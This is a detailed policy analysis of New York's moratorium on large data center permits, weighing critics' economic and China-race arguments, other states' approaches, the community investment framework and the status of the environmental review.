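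The European comparison is the weakest. R Street cites a European Commission announcement that Europe depends heavily on outside suppliers for core digital technologies, and blames over-regulation. Goldwater likewise says that Europe's habit of regulating first has brought slower growth and fewer leading technology companies. Regulation may well be part of the explanation, but Europe's dependence has more to do with who owns the technology than with where the buildings are, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many large data centers inside the European Union. Europeans also worry about relying on companies that answer to a foreign government. A New York business that rents servers in Virginia doesn't have that worry, because both states are under the same federal law.

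### New York's share of the country's data centers

New York has very little of the country's existing data center capacity. In the Morgan Stanley report *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025) put 4 GW at roughly a tenth of US capacity, which implies a national total of about 40 GW. Cleanview counts 205 MW in New York, which would be 0.5% of that total. Quartz (2026) reports that the state has more than 130 data centers, but most must be small, since Cleanview finds only nine large ones with a known capacity.

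The state's share of planned capacity is larger. Jaffe (2026) reports that the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie is tracking 134 GW of proposed data centers nationwide. Cleanview's 9.8 GW for New York would be 7% of that, but Cleanview must count many projects that Wood Mackenzie leaves out, since it lists 135 GW in Virginia and Texas alone. New York's share of Cleanview's own national total would therefore be lower.

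To estimate the possible national loss, suppose that developers would have built half of all planned capacity, in New York and elsewhere. The loss then depends on how many New York projects leave and how much of their capacity other states add:

| New York's viable projects | US capacity lost | Share of the US total |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter leave; other states replace all of it | None | 0% |
| A quarter leave; other states replace half | About 600 MW | 0.9% |
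| All leave; other states replace half | About 2,450 MW | 3.7% |
| All leave; other states replace none | About 4,900 MW | 7.3% |

The percentages use Wood Mackenzie's lower national total, so they are probably too high. The scenario in the last row is very unlikely, because it assumes the rest of the country could absorb none of New York's projects.

Even in the worst case, the pause would not do significant harm for years, because few of the projects it stops could have opened before 2028. Almost none of the projects in the state's queue were under construction.

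### AI investment and economic growth

R Street calls data center investment the equivalent of "a massive private sector stimulus program" and writes that New York "apparently wants to end all that". Its main evidence is a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that AI-related investment added more to growth in 2025 than information technology did during the dot-com boom.

The quotation is accurate, but the finding is narrower than it sounds. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, measured investment in software, research, hardware, and data centers. New York's order doesn't restrict software or research spending. The St. Louis Fed also says the analysis covers only the first nine months of 2025.

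Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 vary widely. The Richmond Fed attributes nearly 92% of growth in the first half of the year to it. *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ To US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, puts the contribution for the year at "basically zero", and cites a St. Louis Fed estimate of 39% for the third quarter.

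Much of the disagreement is about imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100 million but gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $20 million, because GDP measures what the country produces. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes estimates by three Federal Reserve Board economists who corrected for this. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth before they subtracted imports and 0.14 points afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, it added about 0.73 points after the correction, roughly a third of total growth. R Street is therefore right that AI investment has become important to the economy, though the boost varies a lot between quarters.

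R Street also says that Morgan Stanley expects large technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion on AI projects through 2028. In Patkar and colleagues' report, the figure is $2.9 trillion and covers spending on data centers worldwide by all investors. About $400 billion of that is for work other than AI, and the largest technology companies pay for only about half of the total from their own cash. Morgan Stanley's *AI Is Now a Macro Variable. Are You Positioned?* (2026) repeats the figure and also describes it as global.

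R Street's version of the figure is now too low. Morgan Stanley's *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026) forecasts that the five largest US technology companies alone will invest about $3.4 trillion from 2026 to 2028, including $1.2 trillion in 2027. The forecast covers all their capital spending, including some abroad.

New York's part in this is small. Half of the state's planned capacity would cost about $190 billion at the $38 million per MW of Stream's project. Spread over ten years, that is $19 billion a year, which is less than 2% of what the five companies expect to invest in 2027 and about 0.06% of US output, before subtracting imported chips and servers. The country would lose that much only if every viable New York project disappeared and other states replaced none of them.

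Investors seem to agree that political opposition isn't a major threat to the industry as a whole. Stephen Byrd of Morgan Stanley calls it a valid concern but "more of a speed bump rather than a brick wall". Byrd was recommending AI infrastructure shares at the time, so he had some reason to play down the obstacles.

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, doubts that AI spending kept the economy growing. He thinks high share prices have done more, by making households feel richer and spend more. A delay in New York could weaken this effect only if it worried investors about the whole industry.

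### Worse service for New Yorkers

R Street predicts that AI companies may have to create "special degraded products for the New York market" or add a surcharge for users in the state. It names no company that plans to do either.

Most online services don't depend on a data center in the user's state. When someone in Buffalo asks a chatbot a question, the company can send it to any data center with free capacity. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip between New York City and northern Virginia, about 400 km away, takes around 4 milliseconds. A round trip to Dallas takes a little over 20. Chatbots often take several hundred milliseconds to start answering, so a user wouldn't notice the difference. Companies can train AI models even farther away, because no customer is waiting for a reply.

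Distance matters more in a few cases. Some financial traders compete over millionths of a second and pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's. But the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq run their main trading systems from northern New Jersey, so Wall Street already relies on data centers that New York can't regulate. Banks that keep two live copies of their records also prefer them close together, because each transaction has to wait until both are updated. They can usually keep both copies in data centers well below 50 MW.

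AI could increase demand for data centers close to users. Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners' *AI data centres go local* (2026), a sponsored interview, describes a "decentralised compute transition" toward such sites. Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports that the developer Guild Ventures wants to build a 180 MW data center in Albany and calls it an "edge" facility, meaning one that serves local customers. If applications that need very fast responses become common, the pause could make some of them slower in parts of New York. For now, such applications are a small share of what people do online.

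A surcharge on New York customers would be easy to impose but hard to justify. Companies know their customers' billing addresses, and cloud providers already charge different prices in different regions. But the price generally depends on where the servers are, so a business in Manhattan can rent servers in Virginia at the Virginia price. A company that charged New Yorkers extra would risk losing them to a competitor with the same costs.

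If the pause made computing scarce, prices would rise for customers across the country. New York has about 6% of the US population, so its residents would bear roughly 6% of the cost.

Companies sometimes withhold products from particular states, but usually because of laws on the products themselves. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois and Texas a feature that matched selfies to paintings, apparently because of those states' laws on facial data. R Street counts more than 200 AI bills pending in New York, and some could have a similar effect. The order regulates buildings, so it gives companies no comparable reason to withhold products.

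R Street also warns of "potentially forgone life-saving innovations". The order's exemptions for medical care and research cover some of this work. Drug companies rent commercial computing that isn't exempt, but they can rent it from another state.

### The race with China

R Street's argument about China relies heavily on two Democratic senators. One of them, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, responded to New York's announcement with "China wins". He had said of earlier moratorium proposals that he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". His opinion shows that the objection isn't only Republican, but it isn't evidence about New York's projects, and Pennsylvania is one of the states most likely to gain them.

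The other senator is Chuck Schumer of New York, who led a bipartisan group on AI policy in 2024. In January 2025 he warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". He was especially concerned that China might be first to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work. R Street says the pause undermines his goals. But Schumer was speaking about national policy 18 months before Hochul signed the order, and R Street quotes nothing from him about the pause.

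President Trump has also warned that state regulation of AI cedes ground to China, as Izaguirre reported in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026). The pause would have that effect only if other states did not replace much of the lost capacity, the shortage slowed American AI developers, and the delay lasted long enough for Chinese developers to gain an advantage. The critics mostly assert the result without arguing for these steps.

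The argument has some merit, because computing power is scarce and AI developers need a great deal of it. Morgan Stanley expects demand to exceed supply for years, so even 600 MW is useful, and a large site could support an important training run. But 600 MW is less than 1% of the capacity in the earlier example, and most of it would have opened in 2028 or later. Computing power also isn't the only thing that matters. Morgan Stanley says some small Chinese companies have released models that rival comparable American ones at much lower development costs.

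Some critics suggest that China is behind the opposition to data centers. The subheading of a Free Beacon article says that New York "follows China's advice". The article cites a June 10 letter in which Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to influence opinion on data centers. Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026) reports similar claims from other Republicans in Congress.

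A foreign campaign may well exist, but Cotton wrote his letter before the order, and in it he asks for an investigation instead of reporting the results of one. The opposition also has obvious local causes. More than 350 people came to a town meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, where many opposed plans for a 300 MW data center, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Whether a pause is good for New York also doesn't depend on what China wants.

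Supporters have mostly defended the pause without discussing China. At the signing Hochul said that "no one can accuse New York of fearing innovation", and WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a copy of her announcement, promises a "nation-leading regulatory framework". A better reply would be that voters can block data centers even if the governor does nothing. If clear standards and payments to host towns reduce local opposition, New York might eventually build more than it would have without the pause. This is speculative until the state finishes the standards.

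### Whether other states are following

The claim that the pause harms the whole country would be much stronger if other states adopted similar pauses. Randolph (2026) says in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that the state could become a test case for the rest of the country. Senator Gonzalez told Axios that the order would "certainly support" other governors who are considering moratoriums.

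Maine nearly adopted a moratorium before New York did. Its legislature passed a pause on data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Mills vetoed it on April 24. Washington Examiner's *Mills vetoes Maine data center ban* (2026) quotes her letter to lawmakers, in which she wrote that a moratorium "is appropriate". She objected to this bill because it didn't exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay.

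The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states, including New York and Maine, that had considered a moratorium by June 8. Some of the proposals were much stricter than Hochul's order:

| State | Smallest data center covered | Proposed end of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1 MW | July 2028, or when all grid requests are fulfilled |
| South Carolina | 5 MW | When the legislature adopts an oversight framework |
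| Pennsylvania | 25 MW | After three years |
| South Dakota | 50 MW | June 2027 |
| Oklahoma | 100 MW | November 2029 |
| Vermont | 100 MW | 2030 |

None of these six bills had passed. The institute lists South Dakota's as introduced, but News From The States (2026) reports that a Senate committee had already shelved it. The same article says that Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, opposes any effort to block data centers. By August, at least 15 states had moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

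No other state appears to have imposed a statewide pause since July. Pennsylvania came closest on August 18, when Governor Josh Shapiro ordered the state's environmental agency to review data center applications only from developers that make a legally binding commitment to his standards (Pennsylvania governor's office, 2026). Developers also need local approval first. Shapiro said companies unwilling to comply will "have to go somewhere else", according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development in Pennsylvania*.

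Under Shapiro's order, a developer that meets the conditions can still get a permit, so it isn't a moratorium. But E&E News' *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* reports that his Republican opponent in the governor's race had called for one. In Texas, Governor Abbott, also a Republican, wants to ban new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, according to Axios. A developer that leaves New York therefore can't assume that either state will readily accept its project.

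Restrictions have spread faster among local governments than among states. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found in early August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, while governors and state lawmakers hesitated to follow New York. McGuireWoods counts more than 100 local bans or restrictions, which it says have blocked or delayed about $64 billion of projects.

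Voters approved more local restrictions on data centers on November 3. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) says voters in 10 states backed restrictions, but the results listed in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) suggest nine, because Harwood's vote was the only one in North Dakota.

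Some of these votes were only advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed data centers, but the city council can still approve them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

It is hard to blame New York for this. Maine's legislature acted in April, and Route Fifty reports that 90% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a ban on June 2, six weeks before Hochul signed the order. Hochul came to support a pause only after May, so she seems to have joined a movement that was already growing. Her order may still make it easier for other governors to do the same.

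Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July, so they have had little chance to respond to New York. Many will meet again in January. Virginia's response would matter most to the country, because the state has about 85 times New York's operating data center capacity.

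## What critics would have had the state do instead

Many of the order's critics accept that data centers need new rules and object only to stopping permits while the state writes them. In the New York Building Congress statement, Carlo Scissura wrote that "no one disputes that New York needs guardrails" and called a blanket moratorium "the wrong tool". The critics' alternatives differ mainly in how the state would treat permit applications filed before the rules are finished.

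| Critic | Alternative | What would happen to a new application |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Write statewide standards faster | DEC would review it under current rules until the standards were ready |
| Nina Roket, real-estate lawyer | Make rules while building continues | DEC would review it now, and later rules might apply |
| CenterState CEO, a Syracuse business group | An enforceable framework | The state would approve it only if it met set conditions |
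| Upstate United | Leave the decision to towns | The town would decide, with state permits as before |

### Faster standards

ITIF's Daniel Castro wants "clear, predictable standards" for energy, water and noise, and says government should "move faster to establish sensible rules" instead of making industry slow down. He doesn't say what the standards should be or how soon New York could have finished them.

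The state had already started on some of the critics' alternatives in Case 26-E-0045, the grid-connection proceeding that the New York Public Service Commission (2026) opened in February. That proceeding was unfinished when Hochul signed the order five months later. The state published its guidance for towns and a draft outline of the environmental study within about nine weeks of the order. The order may therefore have sped up the state's work, but that doesn't prove Castro wrong, because Hochul could have set the agencies the same deadlines without pausing permits.

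Standards that a governor issues quickly may also be hard to enforce. Massachusetts published expectations for developers this year without imposing a moratorium, but the Healey-Driscoll Administration concedes that "in some areas, additional legislative authority is needed".

Roket argues that uncertainty stops deals, but her alternative would also leave developers uncertain. A developer that builds while the state is still writing rules doesn't know what those rules will cost. The developer does at least have a permit and an opening date, which may matter more to its tenant and lender.

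### CenterState CEO's framework

Simpson (2026), in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*, gives the most detailed alternative. Rob Simpson, who runs CenterState CEO, published it on July 8, six days before the order, as an argument against the Act's moratorium. He calls the impulse to pause "logical" but wants "explicit, enforceable" conditions in three areas:

- **Electricity.** A data center would add as much generation as it uses or reduce other demand on the grid. It would also cut its own use at peak times and help pay for transmission lines.
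- **Environment.** The state would approve a project only if it met limits on water use, carbon emissions and land use, and standards for power efficiency.
- **Shared benefits.** Host towns would get lasting tax revenue, and local governments, universities and small businesses would get some of the computing power.

The offer of computing power is unusual and would give a town something a factory or warehouse couldn't. But many developers rent the whole building to one tenant that owns the computers, so the state would have to make the tenant agree too.

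Simpson's electricity condition is stricter than anything in the order, which only tells regulators to consider such requirements. He points to Green CHIPS, New York's incentive program for chip factories such as Micron's, as proof that the state can get good terms from large companies. The comparison is imperfect because only companies that want the subsidy have to accept the Green CHIPS conditions. A data center developer that didn't need state money would agree only for some other reason, such as to get a permit that the state could refuse.

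### Leaving it to towns

Upstate United would leave the choice to local governments, on the grounds that towns already control zoning and site plans and that residents know better than state officials whether they want a data center on a particular road. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) describes the powers towns can use in negotiations and analyzes eight signed agreements between developers and communities.

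Supporters of the Act reply that developers outmatch local governments. The petition *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers* complains that developers are steamrolling volunteer planning boards in rural areas. State guidance and paid advisers could help those boards, but not with the effect on electricity bills. If a 500 MW project raises the price of power across the region, households in dozens of other towns pay more without having a vote on the zoning.

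Local control might not produce more data centers either. Cuddy & Feder has warned developers that local moratoria are "proliferating" in New York and urges towns to limit them to large facilities. Some of these moratoria cover every kind of data center, so they are broader than the state's.

### Georgia's minimum bills

Georgia has kept approving data centers while trying to make them carry more of the financial risk. In January 2025 its Public Service Commission adopted a rule that lets Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, set stricter terms for new customers that use more than 100 MW. The utility may require them to sign longer contracts, pay a minimum bill and cover the cost of new lines and substations as it builds them. Georgia Power must submit these contracts to the commission for review.

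Suppose a data center reserves 200 MW, the utility charges $100,000 per MW a year, and the equipment to serve the site costs $15 million a year. If the data center uses only 50 MW, it pays $5 million and other customers cover the remaining $10 million. With a minimum bill set at 80% of the reserved power, it pays at least $16 million, and other customers owe nothing extra.

*No Free Ride*, by the center-left Washington think tank Third Way, recommends a similar approach for other states, with penalties for companies that reserve far more power than they need or abandon a project.

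Georgia's rule would protect New Yorkers less than it protects Georgians. Georgia Power owns power plants as well as wires, so one contract can cover both. New York's utilities sold most of their plants decades ago and now buy power in regional markets. A minimum bill in New York would pay for unused wires, but a data center could still raise the auction price of capacity for everyone else.

Even in Georgia, other customers could still have to pay for a power plant if the data center closes, because a plant can last 40 years or more, much longer than a typical contract. The rule also allows Georgia Power to set these terms but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't address water, noise or land use.

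### Pennsylvania's GRID standards

Pennsylvania started by offering state support to developers that meet certain standards. Governor Josh Shapiro released the full set, called the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, on May 28. The local station WCCS reports that projects meeting them can get faster permits.

According to *Mid-day Briefing* (2026), a data center news digest, a certified project must:

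- invest at least $250 million
- create 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages and 50 permanent jobs
- pay the full cost of any added power infrastructure

WPSU (2026), a public radio station, adds that developers must consult local leaders early and name the companies that will use the data center. They must also disclose its expected power and water use and submit a plan for community benefits beyond what the law requires.

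The $250 million investment threshold excludes almost no projects, since it would pay for less than 7 MW at the cost of Stream's New York project, $38 million per MW. The requirement of 50 permanent jobs is a more meaningful test, because JLARC found about that many at a typical Virginia data center.

Shapiro's August order added a penalty for developers that won't both sign a community benefits agreement and meet the other terms. Cheuk (2026), in *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight*, explains that these developers must get every local approval, including zoning, before the state starts its review. They may wait as long as they would under a pause.

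*Gov. Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations*, from the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, urges Hochul to veto the moratorium. It contrasts her with Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, who in February promised developers "speed and certainty" in permitting. By August Shapiro was offering that speed only on conditions, which undercuts the paper's argument.

The standards don't solve the problem of capacity prices, because a data center that pays for its own power lines still buys capacity in the PJM auction, and Shapiro can't change the auction's rules by himself.

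### What Texas has adopted and proposed

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, mainly to protect the grid and clear out speculative connection requests. It requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas. In an emergency, the grid operator can order those that connect after 2025 to cut their power use or switch to backup generators.

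The fee alone is unlikely to deter many developers, because a 300 MW data center would cost about $11 billion at Stream's cost per MW. The disclosure rule should do more, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had also applied in New York or Ohio. The emergency cuts are probably the most useful part for other customers. They reduce the risk of blackouts and could let the grid accept more data centers with the same power plants.

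The law does little about water or benefits for host towns. Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*, reports that on September 14 Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to penalize data centers that don't disclose details of their water use. Abbott's proposed ban on new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods would go much further.

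Georgia has concentrated on the cost of serving large users, Pennsylvania on local consent and Texas on reliability. None of these approaches could fully replace the rules New York says it wants to write. New York could combine all three, but it would still need a way to deal with capacity prices.

### The case for pausing first

Supporters of a pause argue that the state needs time. Randolph writes that the newest data centers are arriving at a scale and speed many regulators were not prepared for. Julie Tighe, president of the environmental group NYLCV, says the order "creates the time needed to establish strong guardrails". Even the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, describes moratoria as a way to give governments time to write rules.

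Officials can write rules while DEC processes applications, so needing time to write them doesn't by itself explain why permits must stop. The better argument for stopping permits is that projects approved early could escape the new rules. Under New York's zoning law, a developer that has a valid permit and has done substantial work on a site can usually finish under the old rules. Changes are also more expensive after construction. A state can tell an operator to replace its cooling system or move its generators away from nearby homes, but it is much cheaper to settle this before building starts.

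Announcing a future deadline can also cause a rush for permits. If rules take effect next July, every developer has a reason to get its permits by June, and the state may approve more data centers before the deadline than it would have without the announcement.

The order avoided a rush to break ground because its cutoff was the day Hochul signed it. The Act is more vulnerable to one because it would spare any project under construction by the time it takes effect. A developer planning a 30 MW data center, too small for the order to cover, could try to break ground before she signs the Act. There are no public reports of such a rush.

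Probably few projects could have escaped in a year, because almost none of those in NYISO's queue were under construction. But even one could matter, since Stream's project alone would use more than the state's spare summer capacity.

### Whether New York could have bound pending projects

New York could have applied many of its later rules to pending projects without a pause. Doing so would have been easiest for electricity costs, because a utility customer generally has no right to keep an old rate. The Public Service Commission could have let data centers connect on the condition that they pay whatever rate it later adopted.

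Environmental permits are harder to delay until new rules are ready, because state law generally gives DEC 90 days to decide on a complete application for a major project if it holds no hearing. But applications for large projects often take much longer than 90 days to become complete, because they need an environmental review first. An agency also normally applies the rules in force on the day it decides, so any project still under review when the new standards took effect would have to meet them.

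DEC could have added a condition to earlier permits requiring projects to comply with later standards. Its regulations already let it modify a permit after a material change in the law. Changing permits later would work well for monitoring, reporting and limits on generator use, but poorly for the location or design of a finished building.

Pennsylvania's order suggests another option. DEC could have kept reviewing applications from developers that signed a binding promise to follow the final rules, and set aside the rest. That would have let the most committed developers proceed, but they would have accepted costs that nobody could yet estimate, and some lenders would have refused to finance them.

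The critics are therefore right that the state could have protected ratepayers without a full moratorium. The pause is easier to justify for siting and design, which the state can't easily fix later. It is also simpler to administer than hundreds of permit conditions and gives developers less to challenge in court.

### A divided industry

The technology industry has not been united against the order. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, at first objected to its length. On July 14 the group's president, Julie Samuels, said that "twelve months is far too long" and that a pause that long would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, King reported. In the same statement, she said the group appreciated Hochul's approach and would work with her.

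By October Samuels was more positive. In *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026), she says the governor "took what I think is a pretty moderate position" and that Tech:NYC prefers Hochul's approach over the Act.

These remarks are compatible, because Samuels was comparing the order with no pause in July and with a stricter pause in October. Hochul has yet to decide on the Act, so Tech:NYC has a good reason to praise the order as sufficient. Its support suggests that some of the largest technology companies can accept this moratorium, but doesn't show that technology companies wanted one.

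On the day of the signing, Cuddy & Feder called the order "more sensible" than the Act, which it said would have chilled investment in all types of digital infrastructure. It saw the order as a path to eventually building large data centers. But it warned that these studies can take a long time and that an open-ended moratorium "will certainly pause capital investment", so it urged developers to take part in the proceedings and keep them moving.

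The firm thought the order made the Act unnecessary. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie disagreed, telling reporters that day that the order didn't mean Hochul was looking to veto the bill. Dalban reported that Senator Gonzalez was still campaigning for it at a rally on December 2.

### A million dollars per megawatt

The state finished one of its main tasks on September 15, when Empire State Development, its economic development agency, published the Community Investment Framework. The deadline had been Saturday, September 12.

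The framework recommends that towns ask developers for at least $1 million in local investment per MW of power demand. The town and developer negotiate the amount and timing, and the investment is not a tax or a mandatory fee (*New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt*, 2026). They can spend the money on roads, water systems, housing, schools, child care and much else. The guidance also recommends that towns be wary of nondisclosure agreements and ask for annual public reports on jobs, water and energy.

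Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), a client note on the July draft, says the amounts are significantly higher than towns usually get. Examples from NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*, New Jersey's guide for its towns, and Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* support this:

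| Agreement | Community payment |
|---|---|
| Google, Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $5–8 million per building over 15–20 years |
| QTS, Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Up to $18 million over 18–20 years |
| Maryland developers' offer | $110 million |
| New York's recommendation for 50 MW | $50 million |
| New York's recommendation for 500 MW | $500 million |

The projects differ in size, so the comparison is rough. At $1 million per MW, the charge is less than 3% of the developer's cost for a project like Stream's and about a third of the tax break Stream wants.

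The framework leaves the payment schedule open. If Stream paid $500 million in equal installments over 30 years, the payments would be worth only about $157 million today at a 10% discount rate.

Morales (2026) says in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* that the proposal could bring towns more than $9 billion. Towns would get that much only if developers built more than 9 GW, which is nearly every planned project Cleanview counts, and every town got the full amount. If developers built half of that and towns got half of what they asked for, the total would be closer to $2.5 billion.

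Amazon, Meta and Google didn't immediately respond to Ward's questions about the proposal, and Microsoft declined to comment. Some of the industry's lawyers support such deals in principle. In *Community Benefits Agreements Can Build Trust in Data Center Projects*, Malito, Ronda and Forman (2026) write that "trust and transparency" keep coming up in their discussions across the industry.

Advocacy groups disagreed about how towns should spend the money. Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors state government, warns in *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that these agreements often become payoffs to win local support. The group recommends limiting spending to addressing harms that data centers cause, such as strain on water systems, and excluding child care and school programs. The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Data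 Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), which 46 other organizations signed, asks for heat pumps, batteries and rooftop solar in people's homes.

The final framework kept child care and schools. This choice makes it more flexible for towns but also makes Reinvent Albany's concern more serious, because a developer can offer a playground to a town whose real problem is its water supply.

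### How far the environmental study has got

The study that ends the pause is at an early stage.

| Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|
| Draft scope, listing what the study will cover | Published September 17 |
| Technical conference | Held October 28 |
| Public comments on the draft scope | Due November 4 |
| Final scope | No public report of one |
| Draft GEIS, public comments and hearing | Still to come |
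| Final GEIS and findings | Still to come |

The working group on grid connections was due to report around October 12, but no report appears to be public.

Finishing the study by July looks difficult. If the commission settles the final scope in January, and its staff then need four months to write the draft, two for comments and a hearing, and three for revisions, the pause would end in late October 2027, more than three months after its first anniversary. Faster drafting could save some of that time, but a lawsuit or a major revision could add more.

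Some supporters of the pause want a slower process. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reports that Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for five hearings and a 120-day comment period on the review's scope. That period would have run until mid-January. The commission's deadline was still November 4 when *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, an appeal from the environmental group NRDC, asked people to comment.

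Environmental groups also want a broader study. According to Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), 24 groups told the commission that the draft concentrates on grid connections and misses concerns such as air quality, water and noise. The criticism is somewhat unfair, since the draft does list water, noise, public health and many other effects.

The groups' complaint about the draft's baseline is stronger. An environmental study compares a proposal with what would happen if the state did nothing. The groups say the draft's "no action" case assumes that developers keep building without new protections, so almost any rule would look like an improvement. They want the baseline to be a New York with no new or expanded data centers.

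The groups also ask the state to consider requiring a permit for every new or expanding data center. Even some of the largest can avoid state permits, and the order leaves that gap open. New York City separately asked the commission to clarify how the study will assess combined effects, water and reliability.

On November 16 Earthjustice requested another technical conference. In *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), Earthjustice says that presenters at the October event assumed fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035–2040, and that nobody fully examined renewable energy and storage.

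A broader study might produce better rules, but each addition to its scope makes a longer pause more likely. So developers' fear that the pause will run past its planned end looks more reasonable in December than it did in July, though DPS has not announced a delay.

### What voters think

New Yorkers supported the moratorium by two to one in an August Siena University poll, according to Campbell. But in an October Quinnipiac University poll, only 2% of likely voters named AI data centers as the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22% who named the economy and 19% who named the cost of living.

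In a September Siena poll, 63% of voters said they would not want a data center near their part of the state after the moratorium ends. The state's new rules may change some minds, since voters answered before seeing them. But if most people still object when the moratorium ends, developers will have trouble winning local approval under any of the critics' alternatives, especially the one that leaves the decision to towns.
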